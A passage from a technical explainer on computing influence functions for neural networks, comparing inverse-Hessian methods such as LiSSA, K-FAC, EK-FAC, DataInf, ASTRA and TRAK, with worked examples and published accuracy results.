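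A step size that is safe for the full Hessian can still be too large for the Hessians of sampled examples. Suppose a model has one parameter, and 99% of the examples have no curvature while the other 1% have a curvature of 100. The average curvature is 1, so $\alpha=0.5$ is safe for the full Hessian, and on average each step halves the error. But a step that draws one of the curved examples multiplies the error by −49. The mean squared error therefore grows 25-fold with every step, and no realistic number of repeats can average out this error. Using batches of more than 33 examples would stop this growth at the same step size.

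Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, use this to choose the settings without trial and error. They set the step size to $1/(\sigma_{\max}+\lambda)$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. Under an assumption about how the gradients vary between examples, the batch size must then be at least about $2/\sigma_{\max}$ times the sum of all the eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue and the sum can both be estimated from Hessian-vector products alone. The table gives their recommendations for four models with a damping of 5.

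| Model | Parameters | Largest eigenvalue | Smallest batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 11 million | 270 | 100 images | 150 |
| OPT (language) | 1.3 billion | 780 | 30 tokens | 500 |
| Llama-1 (language) | 7 billion | 1,600 | 50 tokens | 1,000 |
| Mistral (language) | 7 billion | 5,600 | 200 tokens | 2,000 |

These figures are for the Gauss-Newton matrix, a substitute for the Hessian without negative eigenvalues. The batches are small, since a single training text can easily contain more than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). Klochkov and Liu ran the method for models with 7 billion parameters on four A100 graphics processors. They also subtract nearby values, but use the network's outputs instead of its gradients, so each product takes three forward passes and one backward pass.

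The number of steps is still a compromise between accuracy and computation. Their formula, $J=2/(\alpha\lambda)$, leaves about 14% of the error in the flattest directions. More steps would reduce this error further, but every query needs its own solve. For Mistral, 2,000 steps for each of 100 queries would require 200,000 matrix-vector products.

### The damping left by stopping early

Stopping the series early has an effect similar to adding damping. If we start from zero and take $J$ steps with the full Hessian, the multiplier for a direction with curvature $\sigma$ is

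$$\alpha\sum_{j=0}^{J-1}(1-\alpha\sigma)^j=\frac{1-(1-\alpha\sigma)^J}{\sigma}.$$

The exact inverse would multiply by $1/\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is much larger than $1/(\alpha J)$, the power in the numerator is close to zero and the result is close to $1/\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is much smaller than $1/(\alpha J)$, then $(1-\alpha\sigma)^J$ is about $1-\alpha J\sigma$, and the result is about $\alpha J$, whatever the curvature. A simple formula with the same two limits is

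$$\frac{1}{\sigma+\dfrac{1}{\alpha J}}.$$

An exact solve with a damping of $1/(\alpha J)$ would give this multiplier. If we have already added a damping of $\lambda$, the total is about $\lambda+1/(\alpha J)$, as Wang and colleagues show. Between the two limits, the formula can be up to about a quarter too low.

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $J=100$, the hidden damping is 0.02. The table compares the exact inverse, the series and the formula at four curvatures.

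| Curvature | Exact inverse | Series after 100 steps | Exact solve with damping 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 | 8.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 39 | 33 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 49 | 48 |

At a curvature of 0.001, the series gives about 49, while the true inverse is 1,000. Reaching 99% of the true value would take about 9,200 steps. If we stop so early that $1/(\alpha J)$ exceeds the largest curvature, every direction gets nearly the same multiplier, and the scores are nearly proportional to the plain product $g_q^\top g_i$.

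Hidden damping matters little when $J$ is well above $1/(\alpha\lambda)$, because the damping we chose is then much larger. Otherwise, two analysts who report the same $\lambda$ but use different step sizes or numbers of steps in effect compute different scores.

Stopping early can also hide negative curvature, which is common in neural networks. At a curvature of −0.001 the true inverse is −1,000, but after 100 steps the series gives about +51, almost the same as for +0.001. With more steps the result grows without limit. Damping prevents this only if it exceeds the magnitude of the most negative curvature.

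Wang and colleagues tested whether the flat directions matter for small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. They used a damping of only 0.0001 and computed influence scores from only the part of the solution along directions whose curvature exceeded a cutoff, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Leaving out the flatter directions clearly lowered the linear datamodeling score. This score kept rising after the solution had converged along the steep directions, because it was still improving along the flat ones.

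The same paper found that the linear datamodeling score was very sensitive to LiSSA's step size. The best step sizes on four datasets ranged from 0.01 to 1. Some published comparisons have found LiSSA's scores to be worse than plain gradient products, possibly because the solve was stopped before it converged. Wang and colleagues precondition the series with EK-FAC to speed up convergence along the flat directions, which usually brought the number of steps below 200.

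### Koh and Liang's accuracy tests

Koh and Liang's 2017 tests gave many machine learning researchers their first evidence that these approximations could match actual retraining. For the logistic regression on digits described earlier, they compared predictions with retraining for one misclassified test image and the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. Conjugate gradients gave predictions that closely matched retraining, and LiSSA with 10 repeats was also accurate. With a single repeat, LiSSA's estimates were noisier but still identified the most influential images.

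*Influence Functions and the Hessian Estimation* repeats this test with the same number of images and parameters. Estimates from direct inversion and conjugate gradients agreed almost perfectly with retraining, while those from LiSSA showed the right trend with visibly more scatter. Keeping only the diagonal of the Hessian was much less accurate, even though the model is only a logistic regression.

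Koh and Liang also tested a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. It had 2,616 parameters, and they trained it on a tenth of the digits. After 500,000 steps it still hadn't reached a minimum, and another 500,000 steps on the full training data lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The network's Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added a damping of 0.01 and solved with conjugate gradients. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

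To measure the actual changes, they removed each image and continued training from the fitted weights for 30,000 steps. This avoids the noise from a new random initialization, but it measures how the existing solution shifts rather than what a network trained from scratch without the image would have learned.

In the earlier test on a support vector machine, increasing the smoothing a hundredfold lowered the correlation only from 0.95 to 0.91. This suggested that influence functions can still work when the loss has corners, although the model was linear and its loss convex.

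These models were too small to show whether the iterative methods work on models large enough to need them. The convolutional network's Hessian has fewer than 7 million entries, so Koh and Liang could have inverted it directly. The logistic regression had a penalty of 0.01 on its squared parameters, which keeps the curvature away from zero and makes the equation easier to solve. Koh and Liang also reported no comparison of LiSSA with retraining for the convolutional network, the only one of these models whose Hessian had negative eigenvalues.

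Koh and Liang also checked the estimates against retraining only for the images with the largest estimated influence, so the tests couldn't reveal an influential image that the estimates had missed. A correlation of 0.86 in a network with 2,616 parameters is little evidence of accuracy in networks with thousands of times as many, where later studies often found much weaker agreement.

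## Structured approximations to the Hessian

Conjugate gradients and LiSSA must be rerun for every new query. If the Hessian had a simpler structure, we could invert it once and reuse the inverse, as we can for a small logistic regression. For neural networks, researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, keep one block of that matrix for each layer, and replace each block with a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices (K-FAC). Each of these steps discards some information, so they then correct the eigenvalues of the result to recover part of what was lost (EK-FAC).

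### From the Hessian to the Gauss-Newton matrix

A network's parameters determine its outputs, and the outputs determine the loss. Let $u_i$ be the outputs on example $i$, $J_i$ the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters, and $\ell_i$ the loss as a function of the outputs. Differentiating twice splits the Hessian into two parts:

$$H=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i}J_i^\top\big(\nabla^2_u\ell_i\big)J_i}_{G}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i}\sum_k\frac{\partial\ell_i}{\partial u_{ik}}\,\nabla^2_\theta u_{ik}}_{R}.$$

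The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ is the Hessian of the loss when the network is replaced by its linear approximation at the current parameters, so its curvature comes only from the loss function. The remainder $R$ contains the second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the parameters, each weighted by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output.

The earlier two-weight network, with weights of 2 and 3 and a target of 5, has an error of 1. The derivatives of its output with respect to the weights are 3 and 2, so the Hessian splits as

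$$\begin{pmatrix}9&7\\7&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}9&6\\6&4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian's eigenvalues are about 13.9 and −0.9, while those of the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ are 13 and 0. $G$ never has a negative eigenvalue if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, so any positive damping makes it invertible. But $G$ omits $R$, and *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) points out that $R$ can hold real information about the curvature.

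The substitution is exact if the outputs are linear in the parameters, or if the model fits every training example so well that the loss no longer changes with the outputs. If the target in the two-weight network were 5.9 instead of 5, the error would be 0.1, and the entries of $R$ would shrink from 1 to 0.1. Very wide networks can also behave almost linearly in their parameters during training. In networks with piecewise-linear activations, such as ReLU, $R$ can be nonzero only for pairs of weights in different layers. The same is true of the two-weight network, because its output is linear in each weight when the other is fixed.

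For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, $G$ equals the Fisher information matrix. We can estimate this matrix without second derivatives by drawing a label from the model's own predictions for each training input, computing the gradient of the loss for that label, and averaging the outer product of each gradient with itself.

Some methods use the actual training labels instead, which gives the empirical Fisher. Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, consider this a weaker substitute because it equals the Hessian only if the exponential of minus the loss is linear in the parameters, which is a stricter condition. The empirical Fisher and $G$ can differ a lot in a well-fitted model. In the two-weight network they happen to be equal when the error is 1, but when the error is 0.1,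 $G$ is unchanged and the empirical Fisher is a hundred times smaller.

### One block per layer

The Gauss-Newton matrix is as large as the Hessian. The next step keeps only the entries for pairs of parameters in the same layer:

$$G\approx\begin{pmatrix}G_1&&\\&\ddots&\\&&G_L\end{pmatrix}.$$

We can then invert each block separately. For 100 layers of equal size, this reduces storage a hundredfold and the work of inversion ten-thousandfold.

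The blocks leave out how a change in one layer can substitute for a change in another. In the two-weight network, each weight is its own layer, and raising either one raises the output. With a damping of 1, the example's influence score on itself is 0.93 using all of $G$ and 1.7 using separate blocks. The second score is higher because each weight's change is computed as if the other were fixed, so the two changes together move the output too far.

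Dropping the entries between layers is harmless if different layers change the outputs in perpendicular directions, after weighting by the curvature of the loss. Hong and colleagues cite a proof for linear models and networks with one hidden layer. It shows that, at random initialisation, the entries outside the blocks become small relative to those inside as the number of classes grows. In Hong and colleagues' own experiments, the share of curvature between layers rose strongly with depth.

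### K-FAC: two small matrices per layer

The Hessian block for a single layer can still be far too large to invert. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so its block has about $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries.

Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, proposed a much smaller substitute, K-FAC, as a way to speed up training. Let $a$ be the inputs to a linear layer and $\delta$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. The gradient for the weight that connects input $j$ to output $k$ is $a_j\delta_k$, so the layer's whole gradient is a list of such products, which we write as $a\otimes\delta$. The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product. For matrices, $A\otimes B$ is a large matrix that contains one copy of $B$ for each entry of $A$, multiplied by that entry. *Kronecker-factored Approximate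 Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial, shows that these products arise naturally in a network's curvature. The only approximation in K-FAC is to average the two factors separately:

$$G_l=\mathbb E\big[(aa^\top)\otimes(\delta\delta^\top)\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb E[aa^\top]\otimes\mathbb E[\delta\delta^\top]=A\otimes B.$$

Here $\mathbb E$ is an average over the training inputs, with labels drawn from the model's predictions. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the product of the inverses, $A^{-1}\otimes B^{-1}$, so we never have to build the large matrix. If we arrange the layer's part of the query gradient as a matrix $V$ with a row for each output and a column for each input, the inverse Hessian-vector product for that layer is simply

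$$B^{-1}\,V\,A^{-1}.$$

The table gives the sizes for the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, at four bytes per number. The last row is for EK-FAC, which stores eigenvectors and one corrected eigenvalue per weight.

| Approximation | Numbers stored | Memory | Operations to invert or decompose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full block | $2.8\times10^{14}$ | 1.1 petabytes | about $5\times10^{21}$ |
| K-FAC | 34 million | 134 megabytes | about $10^{11}$ |
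| EK-FAC | 50 million | 201 megabytes | about $10^{11}$ |

The factors take up the same amount of memory however much data we use to estimate them. For an image generator, *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) estimates them from a sample of training images, noise vectors and noise levels.

K-FAC ignores any dependence between $a$ and $\delta$ across examples, such as when inputs are large exactly when the errors are large. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (*DataInf*, 2023) note that the approximation is accurate if either $aa^\top$ or $\delta\delta^\top$ is nearly the same for every example. It is also exact for a single example, and for deep linear networks with squared error. In these networks, the output's curvature passes back through the same weights for every input, so $\delta\delta^\top$ has the same average for every example.

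K-FAC can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and the data contain two examples. The first has inputs $(2,0)$ and an average squared output gradient of 1, and the second has inputs $(0,1)$ and an average squared output gradient of 9. The true block is diagonal, with curvatures 2 and 4.5. K-FAC multiplies the average input matrix, which has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal, by the average squared gradient, 5. This gives curvatures of 10 and 2.5, which reverses which direction has the higher curvature. For a training gradient of $(1,1)$ and a query gradient of $(1,-1)$, the true score without damping is 0.28, but the undamped K-FAC score is −0.30.

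Kwon and colleagues doubted that K-FAC would work for transformers or for models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, because it depends on the form of each layer's gradient. Mlodozeniec and colleagues think it can work for general architectures. The networks in diffusion models combine linear, convolutional and attention layers, and K-FAC has versions for layers that apply the same weights at many positions, though these versions need extra assumptions about how the positions relate.

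### EK-FAC: correcting the eigenvalues

K-FAC gets both the directions and the amounts of curvature from $A$ and $B$. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, keep the directions but measure the curvature along each of them. Let $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ hold the eigenvectors of $A$ and $B$, and let $Q=Q_A\otimes Q_B$. K-FAC's curvature along each column of $Q$ is an eigenvalue of $A$ times an eigenvalue of $B$. EK-FAC replaces it with the average squared gradient along that column:

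$$G_l\approx QDQ^\top,\qquad D_{kk}=\mathbb E\Big[\big(Q^\top(a\otimes\delta)\big)_k^2\Big].$$

Estimating $D$ takes another pass through the data. In the example with two inputs, the columns of $Q$ are the coordinate axes, and EK-FAC recovers the correct curvatures of 2 and 4.5.

The eigenvectors also make damping easy. As *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) points out, adding a constant to the diagonal of $A\otimes B$ breaks the Kronecker structure, so we can no longer invert the two factors separately. With the eigenvectors, we add $\lambda$ to each eigenvalue and get

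$$(G_l+\lambda I)^{-1}\approx Q\,(D+\lambda I)^{-1}Q^\top.$$

EK-FAC is exact for a block whose true eigenvectors are the columns of $Q$, but it can't rotate them if they are wrong. If we change the two inputs to $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, and let the squared output gradients be 9 and 1, the true block and both approximations to it are

$$\begin{pmatrix}20&8\\8&5\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}20&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

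The diagonal is already right, so the correction has no effect, and the 8s remain missing. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC's error depends only on its eigenvalues and is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models. But they assume that the true matrix has the same eigenvectors as the approximation, which rules out this kind of error.

George and colleagues prove that, for the chosen eigenvectors, $D$ is the diagonal that minimizes the sum of squared errors over all entries of the matrix. By this measure, EK-FAC is never further from the true block than K-FAC. They add that a closer matrix doesn't guarantee a closer inverse product. An error of 0.01 is negligible for a curvature of 100, but if the true curvature is 0.01, the same error could halve the multiplier in an influence score or, without damping, make it infinite.

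*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, compared EK-FAC with exactly computed curvature in small test cases. The two agreed very closely, with cosine similarity between 0.997 and 0.9996. However, a cosine near 1 can hide errors along directions that contribute little to a vector's length, and the comparison involved no retraining.

### DataInf: averaging the inverses

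DataInf avoids both eigenvectors and iteration. Kwon and colleagues designed it for models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a pair of thin matrices for each adapted layer. Their starting point is the empirical Fisher for each layer, with damping. If $g_i$ is now the layer's part of the gradient on example $i$, DataInf exchanges the inverse of an average for an average of inverses:

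$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1}=\frac1\lambda\Big(I-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{g_ig_i^\top}{\lambda+\|g_i\|^2}\Big).$$

The last expression comes from the Sherman-Morrison formula, since each $g_ig_i^\top$ has rank one. Applying this expression to a query gradient takes only dot products, so a layer with $p_l$ parameters needs on the order of $np_l$ operations and memory for about $p_l$ numbers.

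Replacing the inverse of an average with the average of the inverses is exact only when all the matrices are equal. Suppose there is one parameter, the damping $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the squared gradient is 0 for half the examples and 2 for the other half. The correct inverse is $1/1.1$, or 0.91, but the average of the inverses is $(10+0.48)/2$, or 5.24. The examples with zero gradient dominate this average because each one contributes $1/\lambda$, the largest possible inverse.

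In a layer with many parameters, each gradient changes the multiplier along only one direction and leaves it at $1/\lambda$ in every orthogonal direction. The matrix that DataInf subtracts from the identity has eigenvalues that sum to less than 1, however many parameters there are, so at most nine directions can have their multiplier reduced by 10% or more. DataInf can reduce the weight of a few dominant directions when comparing two gradients, but is otherwise almost the same as a plain gradient product.

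Kwon and colleagues prove that, for bounded gradients and fixed damping $\lambda$, the error in DataInf's approximate inverse is at most of order $p_l^2$, where $p_l$ is the number of trainable parameters in layer $l$. The constant in their proof contains $1/\lambda^3$, so halving the damping makes the bound eight times as large. They suggest the bound may be pessimistic, but because of it they recommend DataInf for LoRA, where each layer has few trainable parameters.

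DataInf was tested on RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on four text classification tasks with 20% of the labels flipped. On one task, with adapters of rank 1, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with scores from exact solutions of the damped equation for each layer. The correlation was 0.50 for plain gradient products and 0.45 for LiSSA. DataInf's correlation generally fell as the rank of the adapters increased, as the theory suggests. LiSSA ran for only 10 iterations, while Klochkov and Liu later recommended 150 to 2,000 for other models, so this is a weak test of LiSSA. The exact solutions still use the empirical Fisher and a separate block for each layer, so a high correlation with them doesn't imply a high correlation with retraining.

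On one task, DataInf computed 4,500 influence scores in 13 seconds, compared with 70 seconds for LiSSA and more than three hours for the exact solution. It found the flipped labels about as well as the exact solution did.

The same paper fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat on ten types of arithmetic word problem and checked whether the highest-ranked training examples were of the same type as the query. DataInf got 99.9% of them right, while plain gradient products got 26%. Removing a few dominant directions may be enough here if all the problems share large gradient components unrelated to their type. But a matching type is only a proxy for influence, and nobody retrained the model without the selected examples to measure the influence itself.

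*HyperINF* (Zhou, Fan and Jaggi, 2024) tested the inversion itself on random matrices and found that DataInf's error grew with the dimension, while LiSSA converged only in limited cases, such as with many samples. HyperINF's own method uses Schulz's iteration, which improves an estimate $X$ of $M^{-1}$ by replacing it with $X(2I-MX)$. Each step squares the error $I-MX$, so an error of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001. Fewer than 20 steps were enough in these tests.

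Schulz's iteration multiplies whole matrices, so Zhou and colleagues first shrink the matrix to be inverted. They assume that the columns of a LoRA gradient are independent and identically distributed with mean zero, which amounts to a Kronecker product with the identity as one factor. At rank 16, the matrix then needs 1/256 of the memory. The random-matrix test measures how well each method inverts a given matrix, not the error from this assumption.

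### Which step costs the most accuracy

A closer approximation to the Hessian doesn't necessarily give better influence scores, because the derivation's other assumptions may fail. Hong and colleagues tested this on networks small enough that they could compute every version of the matrix, from the full Hessian to K-FAC. They used 1,617 training images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and fully connected networks with one to eight layers. To compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS), they drew 100 random halves of the data and trained 50 models on each, about 5,000 training runs per setting.

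Curvature error was measured by multiplying a training gradient by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian. A perfect inverse would return the original gradient. In general, methods with lower error had a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS). The full Hessian was best or nearly best, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix, its block-diagonal version, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

The next table shows each step's share of the total drop in LDS from the Hessian to K-FAC, for networks with eight layers of 16 units. A negative share means the step raised the LDS. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

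| Step | Share of added error after 10 / 100 / 1,000 epochs | Share of lost LDS after 10 / 100 / 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% / 3% / 0% | 72% / 19% / 5% |
| Gauss-Newton to separate blocks | 7% / 13% / 8% | 13% / 26% / 47% |
| Separate blocks to EK-FAC | 30% / 27% / 51% | −2% / 30% / 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% / 58% / 41% | 18% / 24% / 39% |

Going from EK-FAC to K-FAC, which only changes the eigenvalues, accounts for 41% to 60% of the added error. The paper's abstract also attributes most of the loss in influence quality to this eigenvalue mismatch, but here the mismatch accounts for at most 39% of the lost LDS. After 10 epochs, the Gauss-Newton step accounts for most of the lost LDS but only 4% of the added error. The network still makes large prediction errors at this stage, so the remainder $R$ is large. By 1,000 epochs, $R$ has shrunk, and separating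 the layers accounts for the largest share of the lost LDS.

Hong and colleagues' error measure may explain part of the mismatch between the two columns. Like the residual in conjugate gradients, it changes little with errors along flat directions, although the influence scores depend heavily on those directions.

All the methods did worse in deeper networks, and the gaps between them widened. K-FAC's eigenvectors also matched the true ones less closely in deeper networks, and correcting the eigenvalues can't fix that. Changing the width had less effect.

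The experiments cover one small dataset and no convolutional networks or transformers. Instead of using damping, Hong and colleagues set the inverse to zero along directions with curvature below 0.0001 in magnitude, and they didn't test other cutoffs. Most analysts use damping, which makes errors in eigenvalues much smaller than $\lambda$ have little effect on the inverse, so the shares could be quite different with damping.

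Evidence on the eigenvalue correction in larger models is mixed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that it notably improved attribution for diffusion models. In Heo and colleagues' retraining tests on GPT-2, EK-FAC did best among the methods that scale to billions of parameters. But *Under the Influence* found no clear improvement over K-FAC on GPT-2-type models and left the correction out of its main experiments. That paper applied both methods to compressed gradients and checked whether the top-ranked examples had a known property, such as a particular grammatical construction, so its result doesn't directly contradict the retraining tests.

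### ASTRA: using EK-FAC to speed up the Neumann series

EK-FAC gives an answer quickly, but more computation can't improve that answer once the factors and eigenvalues are accurate. The Neumann series has the opposite problem, since it converges to the right solution but can take thousands of steps. Wang and colleagues combine the two in a method called ASTRA. If $P$ is the EK-FAC matrix and $\tilde G_k$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix for a random batch, each step is

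$$u_{k+1}=u_k-\alpha\,(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\Big[(\tilde G_k+\lambda I)\,u_k-g_q\Big].$$

The bracketed term is the same as in LiSSA, except that the Gauss-Newton matrix replaces the Hessian. Multiplying it by the EK-FAC inverse preconditions the iteration, rescaling each direction so that steep and flat ones converge at similar rates. The damping $\tilde\lambda$ in the preconditioner can differ from $\lambda$ because it affects only the speed of convergence. If the iteration starts from zero with $\alpha=1$ and $\tilde\lambda=\lambda$, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC solution, and later steps correct its errors.

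Preconditioning with EK-FAC speeds up the series in the two-parameter example with curvatures 10 and 0.1. The plain series with a step size of 0.1 needed 459 steps to come within 1% of the exact value in the flat direction. Suppose EK-FAC estimates the curvatures as 8 and 0.15, errors of 20% and 50%. Used alone, it gives a score of −0.21, about half of the exact −0.4. With $\alpha=1$ and no damping, each preconditioned step multiplies the remaining error by −0.25 in the steep direction and by 1/3 in the flat one. After five steps, the values in both directions are within 1% of exact, and the score is −0.398.

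ASTRA solves the equation for the full Gauss-Newton matrix, so it removes the errors from separating the layers and from the Kronecker factors. It still omits the remainder $R$, which caused most of the loss in Hong and colleagues' networks after 10 epochs. Each step requires a matrix-vector product on one batch and a few multiplications with the small EK-FAC matrices. All queries share the EK-FAC decomposition, but each needs its own iterations.

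Wang and colleagues compared the methods on two tabular regression datasets, three image datasets and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations, and a step size of 0.01 worked in all four settings for which they reported convergence curves. The curves cover only one arbitrary query per dataset, so they don't show how the number of iterations varies between queries.

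With a single trained model, ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings and beat EK-FAC in most. Averaging the scores from several models trained with different random seeds often raised the LDS to 0.6. ASTRA's largest gain over EK-FAC was for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where the averaged scores had an LDS of 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EK-FAC. For convolutional layers, EK-FAC also assumes that gradients at different positions in an image are uncorrelated and have the same statistics. ASTRA corrects the errors from these assumptions too.

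Averaging influence estimates over separate training runs helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. Averaging partly cancels the differences between runs, but it doesn't cancel an error that every model's EK-FAC approximation shares. If the inverse-Hessian solve is accurate, variation between runs makes up more of the remaining error, so averaging removes a larger share of it.

An accurate solve matters partly because low-curvature directions clearly affected the LDS in the previous section's experiment. Preconditioning made the solution converge much sooner along these directions. Computing the true eigenvectors would have taken too much computation, so Wang and colleagues used those from EK-FAC to separate high-curvature directions from low-curvature ones.

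ASTRA's advantage depends on the damping $\lambda$, which was very small in this experiment. The gain over the plain series was larger here than in the main comparisons. With a large $\lambda$, all the flat directions have a multiplier close to $1/\lambda$, so a more accurate solve changes the scores much less.

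## The cost of training gradients: projection, compression and storage

With EK-FAC, the inverse Hessian-vector product for a new query takes only a few matrix multiplications per layer. The main remaining cost is the pass through the training set to compute every example's gradient. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn et al., 2024) puts this at about the cost of one epoch of training, which often exceeds a million dollars for a large language model. If we handle each query separately, we have to repeat the pass every time.

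The training gradients don't depend on the query, so we could compute them once and store them. But at half precision (two bytes per number), one gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB. A million of them would fill 16 petabytes, so we have to compress them.

Most compression methods multiply the gradients by a matrix $P$ with $k$ rows and $p$ columns, where $k$ is now the number of coordinates we keep. The score becomes

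$$(Pg_q)^\top\big(PHP^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1}(Pg_i).$$

We store only the $k$ numbers in $Pg_i$ for each example, and the matrix we invert is $k$ by $k$. If $k$ is 4,096, a stored gradient takes 8 KB.

The result depends on which directions $P$ keeps. In the earlier two-parameter example, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the exact score was −0.4. Keeping only the steep direction gives 0.1, keeping only the flat one gives −0.5, and projecting onto the direction halfway between them gives 0.19.

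### Arnoldi iteration: keeping the steepest directions

Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, keep the directions in which the Hessian has the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. They find these directions with Arnoldi iteration, a method from 1951 that repeatedly multiplies a random vector $v$ by the Hessian to get $Hv$, $H^2v$ and so on. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along these directions. The algorithm makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones and records how the Hessian acts on them in a small matrix, whose eigenvectors give the directions to keep.

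The curvature matrix is diagonal in these coordinates, so applying its inverse to a gradient only means dividing each coordinate by the corresponding curvature. Each coordinate is the derivative of the loss along one of the kept directions, which forward-mode differentiation computes directly, without holding the full gradient in memory. For an image model with 300 million parameters, the 200 iterations used to find the directions took 15 hours, but the directions can then be reused for every query.

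The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that keeping the directions with the largest Hessian eigenvalues looks backwards, because the inverse Hessian gives those directions the least weight. But when Schioppa and colleagues tried keeping the flattest directions instead, the results were worse. One reason they give is that flat directions are noisier. If we estimate the Hessian from a sample, the variance of the solution along a direction is proportional to one over the squared curvature, so it would be 10,000 times as large at a curvature of 0.1 as at 10. They also show that leaving out flat directions barely changes the quadratic approximation to the training loss, though the query's loss can still change steeply along those directions.

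Their tests measured how well self-influence finds bad data, not how well influence scores predict the effect of removing an example. For handwritten digits with 20% of the labels wrong, they scored rankings by average precision, which is 100 if every mislabelled image comes first. Arnoldi iteration with 100 directions scored 92.9 in two seconds, and LiSSA scored 95.0 in 82 minutes. Random directions, chosen without the Hessian, scored 93.9, so Arnoldi iteration's use of curvature didn't help on this task.

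Schioppa and colleagues computed self-influence, using only 10 directions, for 100 million German-English sentence pairs from the web. A translation model trained on the 10% of pairs with the lowest self-influence scored 30.8 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. The score was 28.6 when they selected pairs using random directions without the Hessian, and 17.8 when they trained on all the pairs. At their speed of 2.2 million pairs per hour, scoring the whole dataset would take about 45 hours.

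### TRAK: random projection

Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, replaces the network with its linear approximation at the trained parameters. A binary classifier then becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output. TRAK multiplies each of these gradients by a random matrix to get a short vector $\phi_i$ and applies the Newton-step formula for logistic regression. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) notes that two parts of that formula, the leverage correction and the weights on the curvature, make no difference to how well the scores predict. Without them the score is

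$$\phi_q^\top\Big(\sum_{j=1}^n\phi_j\phi_j^\top\Big)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-\pi_i),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the model's probability for the correct label. The $k$-by-$k$ matrix comes from the stored vectors, so TRAK needs no Hessian-vector products. On an image task and a language task, TRAK matched the linear datamodeling score (LDS) of datamodels, which fit their scores to the outputs of thousands of retrained models. It took 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

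*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual argument for random projection, the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, isn't enough to justify it for influence functions. The lemma states that a random projection to $k$ dimensions roughly preserves the distances between $n$ points if $k$ is proportional to $\log n$, and $\log n$ is only about 14 for a million examples. But preserving distances doesn't control what happens when we invert the projected curvature matrix. Without damping, $k$ must be at least the rank of the original curvature matrix. Otherwise the projection sends some gradients with positive self-influence to zero. In a network with more parameters than examples, the rank is typically about $n$, so each stored gradient would need about as many coordinates as there are training examples.

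Damping reduces this requirement. If the curvature matrix has eigenvalues $\sigma_j$, its effective dimension is

$$d_\lambda=\sum_j\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j+\lambda}.$$

A direction counts almost fully toward the effective dimension $d_\lambda$ if its curvature is well above the damping $\lambda$, and hardly at all if it is well below. Suppose 10 directions have a curvature of 1 and another 1,000 have a curvature of 0.001. The rank is 1,010, but the effective dimension is about 19 with a damping of 0.1 and about 510 with a damping of 0.001. To keep the error below a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the geometric mean of the two gradients' undamped self-influences, $k$ has to be of order $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$. In experiments with 5,000 training examples, Hu and colleagues found that a $k$ of 10 to 100 times the effective dimension was enough.

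This guarantee covers gradients in the span of the training gradients. A query's gradient can also have a component outside that span. This component doesn't affect the exact score, but the projection mixes it with the rest of the gradient and adds an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt k$.

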